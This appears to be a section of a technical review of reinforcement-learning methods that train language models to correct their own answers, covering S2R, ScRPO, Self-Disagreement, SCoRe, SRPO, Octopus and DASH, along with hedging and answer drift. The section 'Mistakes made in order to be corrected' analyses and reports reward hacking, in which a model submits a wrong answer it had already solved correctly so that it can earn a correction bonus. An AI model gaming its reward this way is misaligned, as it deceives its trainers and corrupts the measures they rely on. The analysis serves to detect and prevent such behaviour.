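*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to alternate between solving and checking within one trace, trying again if it finds an error and stopping if it doesn't. The model first learns this by imitating examples made from its own failed attempts, each followed by a check that identifies the failure, and a final correct solution. The trainer masks the failed attempts so that the model learns from the checks and the correct solution without copying the errors.

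They then compare two kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewards the whole trace according to its final answer. The other rewards each solution and each check separately. A solution gets +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a check gets +1 if it judges the solution accurately and −1 if it doesn't. So a wrong first solution gets −1 even if the model repairs it later.

The trainer computes a step's advantage by subtracting the average reward of steps with the same record of earlier rewards. Suppose right solutions earn +1 and wrong ones −1, and that 80% of first solutions are right, but only 30% of those that follow a failure and a correct check. The average rewards are then 0.6 and −0.4. A right first solution gets an advantage of +0.4 and a wrong one gets −1.6, while a successful repair gets +1.4. Successful repairs earn more without any special bonus because they are harder.

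Imitation alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 81.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 83.4% with step rewards and 84.4% with the final-answer reward. Across seven tests, the final-answer reward gave a higher average score for two of three models and a score 0.1 points lower for the third. Both types of reward made the model better at correcting wrong answers and less likely to change right answers to wrong ones. Correction can therefore improve without a separate reward for the repair, at least once a model has learned the pattern.

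The way a model checks its work also affects which errors it can repair. Before this training, when Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked answers by solving the problem again, it approved 91% of right answers but caught only 57% of wrong ones. When it checked them without solving the problem again, the figures were 83% and 68%. Ma and colleagues chose the second method for the training examples, accepting that it would reject more right answers in order to catch more errors.

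*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives credit to an even smaller part of the model's output. Wrong solutions are collected during ordinary GRPO training. After every five rounds, the model receives some of these, is told that they are wrong, and has to write an analysis followed by a corrected solution. If the corrected answer is right, the trainer reinforces only the analysis. The original error gets no credit because it is part of the prompt, and the trainer masks the corrected solution.

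On five mathematics tests of ordinary problem-solving, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 77.8%, compared with 76.4%. On the collected errors, the share of successful corrections rose from 8.4% to a peak of 19.0% for the smaller model and from 15.2% to 31.9% for the larger.

Li and colleagues collected errors only from problems the model solved in about a third to two thirds of fresh attempts. Even after training, starting over would apparently have worked better than correcting the old solution. The model also gets no practice in deciding whether to abandon an answer, because it can always assume the solution is wrong.

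The step-level method that produced the possible lucky switch comes from *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*. It trains the model on pairs of texts, one of which is preferred, and does not use a timed reward. In the first stage, both texts continue from the same correct reasoning, and the model learns to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. In the second stage, the prompt already contains the wrong step, and the model learns to prefer a remark such as "Wait, this doesn't seem right" followed by the correct step over a continuation that builds on the error.

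Averaged over seven models, the first stage alone raised accuracy by 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. With the second stage, the gains were 1.1 and 0.7 points, so practice in correcting errors added only 0.2 and 0.4. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of each error brought the total gains to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

These gains could come from better recovery or from making fewer errors in the first place. With this step-level training, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 33% of its wrong steps and scored 51.0% on MATH. A version trained with S²R, apparently using only its imitation stage, flagged 55% of its wrong steps but scored 48.7%.

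### Challenges that may be right or wrong

Telling a model to look for an error gives it no argument for a different answer. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) tests how models respond when they are given a reasoned argument for another answer. In its disagreement probe, a model answers 327 questions, and 17 challengers then argue against each answer. Fifteen challengers are other models, one is a frozen copy of an untrained model, and one is the tested model itself. The tested model rules on each challenge and gives a final answer.

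The probe separately measures how often a model keeps a right first answer when the challenger's is wrong, and how often it changes a wrong first answer when the challenger's is right. Before training, Qwen3-8B kept 53.3% of its right answers under a wrong challenge and accepted 84.1% of right challenges. Gemma-2 9B kept only 25.1% and accepted 93.2%, which Abbasloo and Cheng describe as close to unconditional surrender.

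Their training method, Self-Disagreement, makes the model argue with itself. It answers a question, then argues against that answer in a separate context, even if the answer seems correct. It doesn't see the reference answer at any point. Finally, it rules on the objection and answers again. The trainer updates the model only on the first answer, the ruling and the final answer, so the model cannot earn more by learning to write weak objections. Apart from penalties for unreadable output, the reward is

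$$R = \beta c_S + 0.4\,c_v + c_T - 0.5\,\text{cap} - 0.5\,\text{stub}$$

The terms $c_T$, $c_v$ and $c_S$ are 1 if the first answer, the ruling and the final answer are correct, and 0 otherwise. "Cap" is 1 if the model gives up a right first answer and ends wrong, and "stub" is 1 if it starts wrong and fails to adopt a right challenge. The multiplier β is 2 when both the first answer and the challenger's are wrong, and 1 otherwise. If the ruling always matches the final answer, the rewards are:

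| First answer | Challenger's answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |

Unlike SCoRe, this method assigns credit to the whole exchange at once, so the reward for the final answer also applies to the tokens of the first answer. However, a wrong first answer can never receive a higher reward than a right one, and first-answer accuracy did not fall during training.

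Abbasloo and Cheng trained both models on 476 questions of intermediate difficulty. They also trained versions with SCoRe and with a reward for single answers alone. The next table gives the results on the probe. The last column covers all cases, including those where both sides were right or both were wrong.

| Model | Training | Keeps right answers under a wrong challenge | Accepts right challenges | Ends right overall |
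|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.3% | 84.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy only | 50.0% | 83.6% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 25.1% | 93.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Accuracy only | 21.1% | 92.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | SCoRe | 28.9% | 90.2% | 54.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Self-Disagreement | 89.5% | 55.4% | 67.4% |

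In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, SCoRe almost eliminated the loss of right answers after a vague warning. Abbasloo and Cheng's version did not protect Qwen3-8B against a wrong argument, but it is not a direct replication, because it used different models and much shorter training. They also describe it as having "no discounting across turns", which could mean that the second attempt's reward did reach the first.

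Self-Disagreement makes models much better at keeping right answers when challenged, but much worse at accepting corrections. Overall accuracy rises partly because wrong challenges to right answers are more common on the probe than right challenges to wrong answers, about 3.2 times as common for the trained Qwen3-8B and 1.6 times for the trained Gemma. For Qwen3-8B, keeping more right answers adds 14.7 points to overall accuracy, while accepting fewer corrections removes 4.0. If the two kinds of challenge were equally common, Qwen3-8B's average success rate would rise only from 68.7% to 71.1%, while Gemma's would rise from 59.2% to 72.5%.

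The models did not merely become more stubborn. In a stricter comparison, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version the same first answers and the same challenges, written by Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. They then biased the untrained models towards their first answers until they changed them as rarely as the trained ones. The trained Qwen3-8B still ended on the right answer more often, by 12.4 and 8.3 points for the two challengers, and Gemma by 7.5 and 4.4. (For Qwen3-8B, they had to add stronger biases than they had planned in advance.)

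The penalties also affect the balance between keeping an answer and accepting a challenge to it. With a stubbornness penalty of 2 instead of 0.5, Qwen3-8B kept correct answers 5.3 points less often and accepted correct challenges 6.5 points more often.

The rewards that came after the challenge made the most difference. In another test with Qwen3-8B, the untrained model gave up a right answer in 10.3% of all cases. Training on the whole exchange but rewarding only the first answer raised this to 14.0%. The rate fell to 2.9% when training also rewarded the final answer, with the same penalties, and required a ruling. Rewarding a correct ruling lowered it to 1.0%. The content of the objections also mattered. Across nine public benchmarks, training with a fixed, vague objection raised average accuracy after a challenge by 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the full method.

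But the method does little to help models repair errors when nobody supplies the right answer. When both the first answer and the challenger's were wrong, Qwen3-8B found the right answer 3.5% of the time before training and 4.3% after. Gemma's rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, and the other training methods lowered it too. On the nine benchmarks, where each model challenged itself, the untrained Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 53.3% on first answers to 50.0% on final answers, while the trained version's rose from 55.6% to 55.9%. After training, the extra round of argument no longer lowered accuracy, but it corrected hardly any more errors than it introduced.

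Abbasloo and Cheng also write that training for accuracy alone increasingly leads a model to discard a correct answer and then recover it. A terminal reward would not penalize this detour. Over 290 training steps, Qwen3-8B's first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, while the share of correct answers it discarded when challenged rose from 31.8% to 38.9%. The upward trend holds across 30 checkpoints, but they do not report how often the model recovered the answers it had discarded.

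### Two attempts and a single trace

SCoRe and Self-Disagreement correct a finished answer. In both, something outside the answer prompts the model to reconsider, and the first answer shows how the attempt would have ended without revision. Inside a trace, the model has to determine when to reconsider without such a prompt, often before it has stated a candidate answer. Forcing an early answer is a poor way to estimate how the trace would have ended without the backtrack.

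The explanation for behaviour collapse also applies to single traces, where successful training can make backtracking rarer simply because the model makes fewer errors to repair. Studies of single traces, too, need to measure how often backtracking turns right answers wrong as well as how often it corrects wrong ones.

The rate at which a model gives in to another model's argument probably does not carry over to doubts that arise in its own working. A model that gives in half the time to another model may be much firmer, or much less firm, about its own doubts. Kumar and colleagues noticed that SCoRe's model occasionally corrected itself within a single attempt, but they did not count how often. Qwen3-8B's first answers on the nine benchmarks were only slightly more accurate after Self-Disagreement than after SCoRe (55.6% against 55.3%), so there is little sign that practice with objections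 improves backtracking inside a trace.

S²R and the step-level method provide more direct evidence, since their corrections happen within one trace. However, S²R requires a check after every solution, so the model doesn't have to choose when to look for an error. The step-level method leaves that choice to the model, but its training data had to include the location of each error, which a reward based only on the final answer cannot provide.

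## Mistakes made in order to be corrected

Methods such as SCoRe give a model extra reward for correcting itself. A correction requires an error, so the bonus can also encourage errors. A model that can already answer correctly may get more reward by first giving a wrong answer and then correcting it. Statistics on corrected answers would still include these cases as successes.

### When a wrong answer pays

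Suppose a model has to answer every problem twice. Training will teach it to plant mistakes if four premises hold together:

1. A trace that goes from wrong to right earns more than one that is right both times. If it earns the same or less, spoiling the first answer gains nothing.
2. The model can tell that it has the right answer, so it can state a wrong one and still come back. If it can't, a spoiled first answer will often cost it the second as well.
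3. The reward for the second answer also reaches the tokens of the first. If the trainer credits each answer only with its own reward, a wrong first answer gets nothing for the later success.
4. Wrong-then-right traces turn up often enough in training for the updates to strengthen them. If the model never writes one, training has nothing to work on.

None of this takes planning. A few accidental wrong first answers are enough to start it.

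The second premise is slightly stronger than the argument needs. A model could write nonsense as its first answer to every problem and make its real attempt second, without knowing any answer in advance. The argument depends on how much worse the second answer is when the model wastes the first. If the model has already worked out the answer, the second is almost no worse.

### What a correction bonus pays for

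*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for which the first premise holds. The reward comes from SRPO, an earlier method by Wan and colleagues for models that reason about images. (Samanta and colleagues' Self-Reset Policy Optimization is a different method with the same abbreviation.) The next table compares Wan and colleagues' reward with SCoRe's at α = 10, assuming that the rewards for both attempts are added together and credited to the whole exchange.

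| First answer | Second answer | SRPO | SCoRe, both rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 0.75 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.25 | −9 |

With $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the four SRPO values reduce to

$$r_2 - 0.25\,r_1$$

so a right first answer costs 0.25 whatever happens next. If the second answer is always right, the model earns 0.75 for getting the first one right and 1 for getting it wrong. If the second is right half of the time regardless of the first, the averages are 0.25 and 0.5.

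In practice the second answer may depend on the first. Suppose the second answer is right 95% of the time after a right first answer. Being right first then earns an average reward of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Spoiling the first answer earns more than this if the second is still right 80% of the time, for an average of 0.80, but less if that rate drops to 60%. The break-even point is a drop of 25 percentage points, and a model that has already derived the answer should easily keep the drop smaller than that.

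SCoRe adds $r_1$, $r_2$ and the bonus $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$. The sum is

$$(1+\alpha)\,r_2 - (\alpha-1)\,r_1$$

which gives 11 for wrong-then-right and 2 for right-then-right when α = 10. The incentive is much stronger than SRPO's. Even if a spoiled first answer cut the second one's success rate from 95% to 20%, spoiling would earn 2.2 on average, against 1.45 for being right first. At α = 1 the first answer makes no difference to the total, and below 1 a right first answer helps. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1, which is precisely the range in which planting could pay.

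What protected their experiments was the timing of the credit, since they gave each attempt only its own reward. If a share γ of the second attempt's reward had reached the first, the first attempt would have earned

$$r_1 + \gamma\left[r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)\right] = \gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2 - (\gamma\alpha - 1)\,r_1$$

A right first answer reduces the first attempt's total reward only if γα is above 1. With α = 10, this happens when more than a tenth of the later reward reaches the first attempt. Kumar and colleagues' variant with γ = 0.8 had α = 1, so it did not reward planting mistakes either. This is consistent with their results on mathematics, where the first answer was right 60.0% of the time with and without the bonus.

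Under GRPO, keeping the bonus for corrected mistakes small does not protect against deliberate ones. Suppose the model always gets a problem right at the second attempt, and one of eight rollouts has a wrong first answer. A plain reward for the second answer would be 1 for all eight, and the model would learn nothing from the group. Under SRPO's reward, the seven rollouts that were right the first time earn 0.75, and the one that corrected itself earns 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −0.38 and +2.65, the same as for seven failures and one success. A bonus of 0.01 instead of 0.25 would give the same advantages.

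The pressure to plant mistakes is therefore strongest on easy problems. On hard ones, some second answers are right and others wrong, and the gap of 1 between them outweighs the 0.25. The model also risks least by throwing away its first answer when the problem is easy.

### The Octopus experiment

Ding and colleagues wanted to teach Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, to correct its own mistakes. They first measured how often such models correct themselves. When they appended "Wait" to the responses of the official reasoning version of the same model, it changed 0.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong. Reinforcement learning with a prompt that encouraged self-correction raised the share of successful corrections only slightly, to under 1%.

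The model first learned a format by imitation. Each of about 10,000 examples contained a complete response, a marker for self-correction and a second complete response. The model itself wrote the first response. A larger model, which was given the correct answer and the first response, wrote the second.

From this starting point, Ding and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with two different rewards. One was binary, 1 if the second answer was right and 0 otherwise, and the other was SRPO's. Both runs used the ViRL-39k problem set and GSPO, a relative of GRPO that calculates advantages in the same way. They left out Octopus, their own method for creating extra training examples, to isolate the effect of the reward.

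With the binary reward, the model's accuracy was nearly the same before and after the marker throughout training. It did not learn to correct itself, but it also can't have made many mistakes in order to correct them, because accuracy would then have been much lower before the marker than after it.

With SRPO's reward, the model began to exploit the bonus after about 200 training steps. It gave wrong first answers despite correct reasoning, then made trivial corrections. Training became unstable, and the model's general reasoning eventually got worse. The simple arithmetic of the reward does not predict this decline in reasoning, since a model that planted errors perfectly would still get its second answers right.

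Ding and colleagues print one of these traces. The problem asks for the length of AB, given that the ratio of AB to AC is 2:5 and AC is 25. The model works out that each part is 5 and AB is 10, checks the ratio, and writes that the correct answer is "(B) 10", but then submits D. After the marker, it solves the problem again by nearly the same method and submits B, which earns a reward of 1 instead of 0.75.

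The trace is good evidence that the wrong answer was strategic. The model had found the right answer before it submitted the wrong one, so the second attempt didn't correct a reasoning error. A single example could still be a slip in submitting the answer. The comparison between runs is stronger evidence because they used the same starting model and problems but different rewards.

The trace about AB is much weaker evidence about intent. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, a short post on the discussion site LessWrong, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A model is reward hacking if it does something its designers did not intend and gets a high reward for it. It is reward-seeking if it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that. A well-known game-playing agent was reward hacking without reward-seeking when it steered a boat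 in circles to collect points, because it had no notion of what a reward is. The trace about AB is also reward hacking. It doesn't mention a reward, a second chance or a reason for choosing D, so it gives no sign of reward-seeking, although a model could have such a reason without writing it down.

Ding and colleagues don't report how many traces followed this pattern. Resampling the submitted letter at different stages of both runs would show whether wrong letters became more common only with SRPO's reward.

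This example is easy to spot because the submitted answer doesn't match the derivation. A false step in the derivation itself, like the slip in the trace for 37 × 48, would receive the same reward, but checking traces for mismatched answers wouldn't catch it.

### From an accident to a habit

The fourth premise concerns how a rare behaviour becomes common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this under GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a share f of rollouts, with an average advantage of $\bar{A}$, each batch changes its log-weight (the logarithm of how strongly the model favours it) by

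$$\Delta w = c\, f\, \bar{A}$$

where c is a constant that depends on the training set-up. So a behaviour that earns a high advantage still spreads slowly while it is rare.

While planted mistakes are rare, a group hardly ever contains two, so on problems the model can already solve, each one gets the advantage of +2.65 calculated above. A change of Δw multiplies their share f by about 1 + Δw, so f grows by $c\bar{A}f^2$ per batch. This means 1/f falls by a constant amount, about $c\bar{A}$, each batch.

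Suppose one rollout in 1,000 contains a planted mistake at the start of training. Halfway to the point where the behaviour takes over, the share is 0.2%. It reaches 1% when 90% of the time has passed and 10% when 99% has passed. The training curves would look flat for a long time and then change suddenly, much like the onset after about 200 steps that Ding and colleagues describe. They don't publish the share of planted mistakes over time, so the match is only suggestive.

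By the same calculation, a behaviour that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to spread. Rarity therefore delays the planting of mistakes, but prevents it only if the share is exactly zero. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trains a very simple simulated policy with GRPO, makes the same point about any trait that goes along with reward. If no available action shows the trait, it can't become more or less common.

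In the Octopus experiment, the share was probably well above zero from the start. The imitation stage had trained the model on many first responses followed by better ones, and 6,000 of the 10,000 examples came from problems the model had sometimes got wrong. The first planted mistakes could have been as minor as misprinted letters. The model could recover from them because it had learned to write a full second solution after any first answer.

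A habit also spreads faster if it is rewarded on many kinds of problem. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reasoning about reward starts out rare and takes over during training. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training tasks have to be for this to happen. Planting mistakes is a different habit, but stating a wrong answer and then correcting it also works on any problem the model can solve, so geometry questions and bar charts can both reinforce it.

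These are rough arguments from small models and simple formulas. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to give researchers numbers for testing arguments like these, most of which have so far been qualitative.

### Keeping the reward away from the first answer

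Ding and colleagues' remedy targets the third premise. In the first stage of their full method, the trainer masks the first response and updates the model only on the second. Because the same parameters produce both responses, training on the second can still change the first, so the trainer also penalises the model if its first responses drift away from those of a reference model.

Masking the first response removes the harmful effect of SRPO's bonus, but it also removes most of the reason for having the bonus. As with SCoRe's bonus, the part of the bonus that depends on the first answer no longer changes the average update.

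Most of the extra push towards correction comes from Octopus, which recombines existing rollouts. The model writes eight rollouts for a problem, each with a first and a second response. Pairing every first response with every second one gives 64 combinations. The trainer keeps the eight originals and adds eight new pairs, balancing successes with failures and favouring pairs that go from wrong to right. This makes wrong-to-right traces much more common, which would speed up the planting of mistakes if training also updated the first response.

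Recombination has a drawback for teaching error recovery. In a recombined pair, the model wrote the second response after a different first response, so the second can't be a reaction to the error that now precedes it. The model therefore practises solving the problem again, and the training prompt also asks for a new solution "from scratch". Starting over can raise accuracy, but it doesn't involve responding to a particular error.

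The trained model does sometimes find its mistake. In one printed example, it has to count the years in which a line on a chart is above 4%. It reads 4.1% for 2010 but writes that this isn't over 4, and counts five years. After an ordinary "Wait, let me recount", it gets five again. In the second full attempt, after the marker, it counts six and notes that it had missed 2010 the first time.

During the first stage, accuracy after the marker became steadily higher than accuracy before it. The same gap would appear if the model were making mistakes in its first responses in order to correct them. The penalty on drift makes this less likely by keeping the first responses roughly as they were, so the gap should come from better second responses.

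In the second stage, the trainer removes the penalty and unmasks some of the first responses, so that the model also gets better at answering directly. It unmasks them only when both answers are right or both are wrong, so a wrong first answer never gets credit for leading to a successful correction. The third premise therefore fails for exactly the traces that could teach the model to plant mistakes.

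Selective unmasking still leaves a small push towards wrong first answers if the second stage keeps SRPO's reward, as the description implies. In the group with seven right-then-right rollouts and one wrong-then-right, it removes the wrong first answer's advantage of +2.65, but the seven right first answers still get −0.38 each because their reward is below the group's average. Training therefore makes right first answers less likely and wrong ones more likely. If the first answer is a simple choice between right and wrong, an eighth of the original push towards wrong answers remains. Balancing the group with failures reverses the sign of the right first answers' advantage, but there are no failures to add when every second answer to a problem is right. Rewarding only the second answer at this stage would remove the remaining push.

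In practice, selective unmasking seems to have been enough. The next table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, all for versions of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| Imitation of the format only | 63.4 |
| SRPO, 16 rollouts | 68.3 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 69.1 |
| GSPO, 16 rollouts | 70.7 |
| Full method | 71.7 |
| Full method without the first stage | 69.8 |
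| Full method with randomly chosen pairs | 68.6 |
| Full method without recombined pairs | 67.4 |

Without the first stage, the model was never trained with the whole first response masked, yet it still scored far above its starting point. That would be hard to explain if it were widely planting mistakes in the damaging way seen earlier. The table also has a fairer test of SRPO's bonus, because Ding and colleagues trained their version of SRPO with GRPO. It scored 0.8 points lower than plain GRPO with 16 rollouts and 0.6 lower with eight, although it also used a different prompt.

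Masking depends on knowing where the first attempt ends. The Octopus format marks this point, and SCoRe puts the second attempt in a separate turn. In an ordinary trace, the model can state a candidate answer, doubt it and change a line of algebra without a clear boundary, so a trainer would first have to find the part to mask.

### Paying for the first answer in full

Another remedy removes the first premise by ensuring that right-then-right never gets less reward than wrong-then-right. For SRPO, adding the missing 0.25 for a right first answer leaves a plain reward of $r_2$. For SCoRe, adding $\alpha r_1$ to the reward for the first attempt makes the total $r_1 + (1+\alpha)r_2$, or 12 for two right answers and 11 for a correction. In terms of potential-based shaping, SCoRe's bonus rewards the change from the first answer to the second but omits the change from no answer to the first, which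 the added term restores.

The drawback is that the model again has little incentive to practise correction, as the binary run showed. Repeating a right first answer is a good outcome, but the model learns nothing from it about the problems it gets wrong.

Self-Disagreement, the method in which a model argues against its own answer, gives a larger reward for a late success without encouraging the model to start with a wrong answer. When the first answer and the challenger's are both wrong, a right final answer earns double credit, but the total is still only 2.4, the same as for two right answers.

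A model whose final answer is always right only breaks even by starting wrong. It could gain if the late success earned triple credit or the first answer earned only half a point. Any realistic model loses by starting wrong, because its final answer might fail, or the challenger might supply the right answer, which brings the total to only 1.4. The protection against deliberate mistakes has to come from these amounts, because Abbasloo and Cheng credit the whole exchange together, so the third premise holds.

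They write that rewarding the correction of a flawed first answer creates an obvious incentive to make the first answer worse, and that this exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase". This is a second observed case, but it is thinly documented. They do not say, when describing the controls, which version of the reward produced the exploit or how often it occurred.

One of those controls is first-answer accuracy. The next table adds up the published shares of correct first answers across all 17 challengers.

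| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 40.1% |
| Accuracy only | 71.0% | 57.8% |
| SCoRe | 70.8% | 55.7% |
| Self-Disagreement | 72.9% | 58.4% |

To check whether a model makes mistakes in order to correct them, it is useful to compare its first answers with those of a model trained for accuracy alone, since that training never rewards a correction. Better first answers than the untrained model's are weak evidence, because a model could make deliberate mistakes on some problems while improving on the rest. In Self-Disagreement, first answers are right slightly more often than those of the accuracy-only models, so there is no sign of deliberate mistakes.

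Abbasloo and Cheng also used α = 10 in their version of SCoRe, where the second reward may have reached the first attempt. If it did, only the penalty on drift and the rarity of successful corrections worked against planting mistakes. Even so, first-answer accuracy was almost the same as with accuracy-only training on Qwen3-8B, and 2.1 points lower on Gemma. The stage with the bonus lasted only 125 steps for Qwen3-8B and 50 for Gemma, and a habit that spreads slowly at first might not have shown up by then.

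Their other main control tests whether the model adopts whatever the challenger proposes. The final answer matched the challenger's 69.3% of the time when the exchange took place but only the first answer earned a reward, and 39% to 42% of the time in the versions that rewarded a correct ruling. This rules out one easy way of appearing to correct errors, but a model could still plant a mistake and fix it without copying anyone. Average accuracy can't rule out occasional planting either, because planting a mistake on one problem in a hundred would lower accuracy by a single point, less than the difference between some of these training methods.

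## Hedging and the moment of commitment

A model hedges when it holds back from an answer, or gives one and then takes it back. This is close to the opposite of planting a mistake, where the model commits to an answer it could have avoided. Researchers use "hedging" for at least three different things, and a reward that changes one of them may not affect the others.

### Three meanings of hedging

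Hedging can mean words of doubt, such as "wait" or "I'm not sure", which a model can write even when its answer is already settled. For example, a trace might read "37 × 48 = 1776. Hmm, is that right? Yes, 1776." If the model would have given 1776 every time someone stopped it before the "Hmm", then the "Hmm" didn't reflect uncertainty about the answer.

Hedging can also mean keeping several answers open. Suppose a trace reads "If n is even, the answer is 12. If n is odd, it is 15. Next, find out which." The trace contains no words of doubt and no probability, but a model forced to answer at that point might output 12 on some runs and 15 on others.

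In work on calibration, hedging means stating a probability that matches the chance of being right. For example, "The answer is 1776. Confidence: 80%" is well calibrated if the model is right about 80% of the time when it writes 80%. The model in this example gives a single answer and doesn't use doubtful language.

Hedging is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedging in 75.3% of models' wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%). But given one right and one wrong answer, choosing the more hedged one would identify the wrong answer only 56% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

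### When an answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested how long models take to commit to an answer by cutting reasoning traces after every sentence and making the model answer immediately. They recorded each forced answer and the model's confidence in it.

Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest jump in a trace was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The jump came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the test, and 13% to 23% of the way through those of Google's gemma-4-26B. After the jump, the forced answer stayed the same, but gpt-oss-20b kept writing words of doubt.

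In many traces, the model held other answers before the jump, with an average confidence of 0.69. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). So the model was undecided mostly early in the trace, but it kept expressing doubt until late. Scalena and colleagues left out traces in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so the figures don't cover the easiest problems.

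Scalena and colleagues tracked when the model settled on its final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. If the model found the right answer and later dropped it, their data would show an early guess followed by a firm commitment to a different answer.

### Doubt before a right answer is dropped

Answer drift occurs when a model reaches the correct answer within a trace but ends on a wrong one. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied it in *When More Thinking Hurts* by controlling how long models reasoned. They stopped a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, and added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish early. On 60 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 28.2% at the smallest budget to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 54.9%.

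They report that once the budget passes about 7,000 tokens, answers change from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, with counts of 83 and 11 at the largest budget. Those counts can't be right as described, because they imply a net loss of 72 correct answers on 60 problems, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

Their reading of individual traces is more informative. They examined 80 cases in which the model dropped a right answer. In 54 of them (67.5%), it explicitly reconsidered the answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it correctly found 220, then wrote that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it made an error while trying another valid method, and in the other 10 the text degenerated.

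Doubt therefore often comes before a model loses a right answer. It presumably also comes before the model corrects many wrong ones, but Zhou and colleagues did not examine a matching sample of corrections. Counting hesitation words helped predict the losses. A threshold that caught 80% of them was correct 64.2% of the time, though counting answer changes did better, at 71.5%. But the hesitation words included "wait", which the researchers' own procedure inserted.

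Of the 312 traces that ran past 8,000 tokens without being forced to, about 71% contained an explicit reconsideration, and these were less accurate than the rest. Hard problems could explain the lower accuracy, since they lead to both more doubt and more errors.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models drifted away from the right answer in tests with and without images, and that shorter traces did not reduce this drift. A trainer who wants less drift may have to target the point where the model leaves the right answer.

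### What commitment costs

A terminal reward does not penalize doubt along the way. The model can state five candidate answers, retract four, and still earn a reward of 1 if the last one is right. Under the stopping rule for early answers, a discount penalizes doubt only for the time it takes.

When each candidate answer is scored, stating one changes the model's expected reward. Suppose a model's first guess is right 40% of the time, and its answer after checking is right 80% of the time. Under a terminal reward, its expected reward is 0.8 whether or not it writes the first guess down as an answer. If the trainer adds +1 for every right candidate and −1 for every wrong one, stating the first guess adds 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. To maximize its expected reward, the model should state a candidate only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a right candidate earns only +0.5, that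 threshold rises to two thirds.

The model may still test hunches without announcing them as answers, or announce them in words that the trainer's program doesn't recognise. The reward would then have changed the wording of the trace without making the model settle on an answer any sooner.

### How DASH divides the credit

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents DASH (Drift-Aware Advantage Shaping), a method designed around answer drift. A program searches each trace for candidate answers, using patterns such as "the answer is X" or a result in a box, and compares each one with the correct answer. The candidates divide the trace into segments, and each segment gets credit according to the candidate at its end.

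Let A be the rollout's ordinary advantage and |A| its size without the sign. A token at position t receives

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \alpha_n A & \text{before the first candidate} \\ +\alpha_+\, d\,|A| & \text{in a later segment that ends in a right candidate} \\ -\alpha_-\, w(t)\,|A| & \text{in a later segment that ends in a wrong candidate} \end{cases}$$

The standard settings are $\alpha_+ = \alpha_- = 1$ and $\alpha_n = 0.1$. The other two factors depend on what happens in the trace:

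- The factor d reduces the credit for repeated confirmation. It starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor γ with each further right segment in a row, down to a minimum. A wrong candidate resets it to 1.
- The factor w makes the penalty grow within a wrong segment. It rises from 1 at the start of the segment to 3 two thirds of the way through, and stays there.

DASH also gives a drifting trace part of the reward for success before the trainer calculates any advantages:

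$$r_{\text{drift}} = r_{\text{incorrect}} + \delta\left(1 - \frac{L_{\text{after drift}}}{L_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

The model keeps more partial reward when it writes less text after leaving the right answer. Lee and colleagues don't give values for γ, its minimum or δ.

The next table gives the credit for each stretch of a trace that states the right answer, switches to a wrong one, returns to the right one and ends there. Credit is shown as a multiple of |A|. The last column uses the settings of the most accurate run, with the growing penalty off and the positive credit halved.

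| Stretch of the trace | GRPO | DASH, standard | DASH, most accurate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first candidate (right) | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| From there to the wrong candidate | +1 | −1, growing to −3 | −1 |
| From there back to the right one | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |

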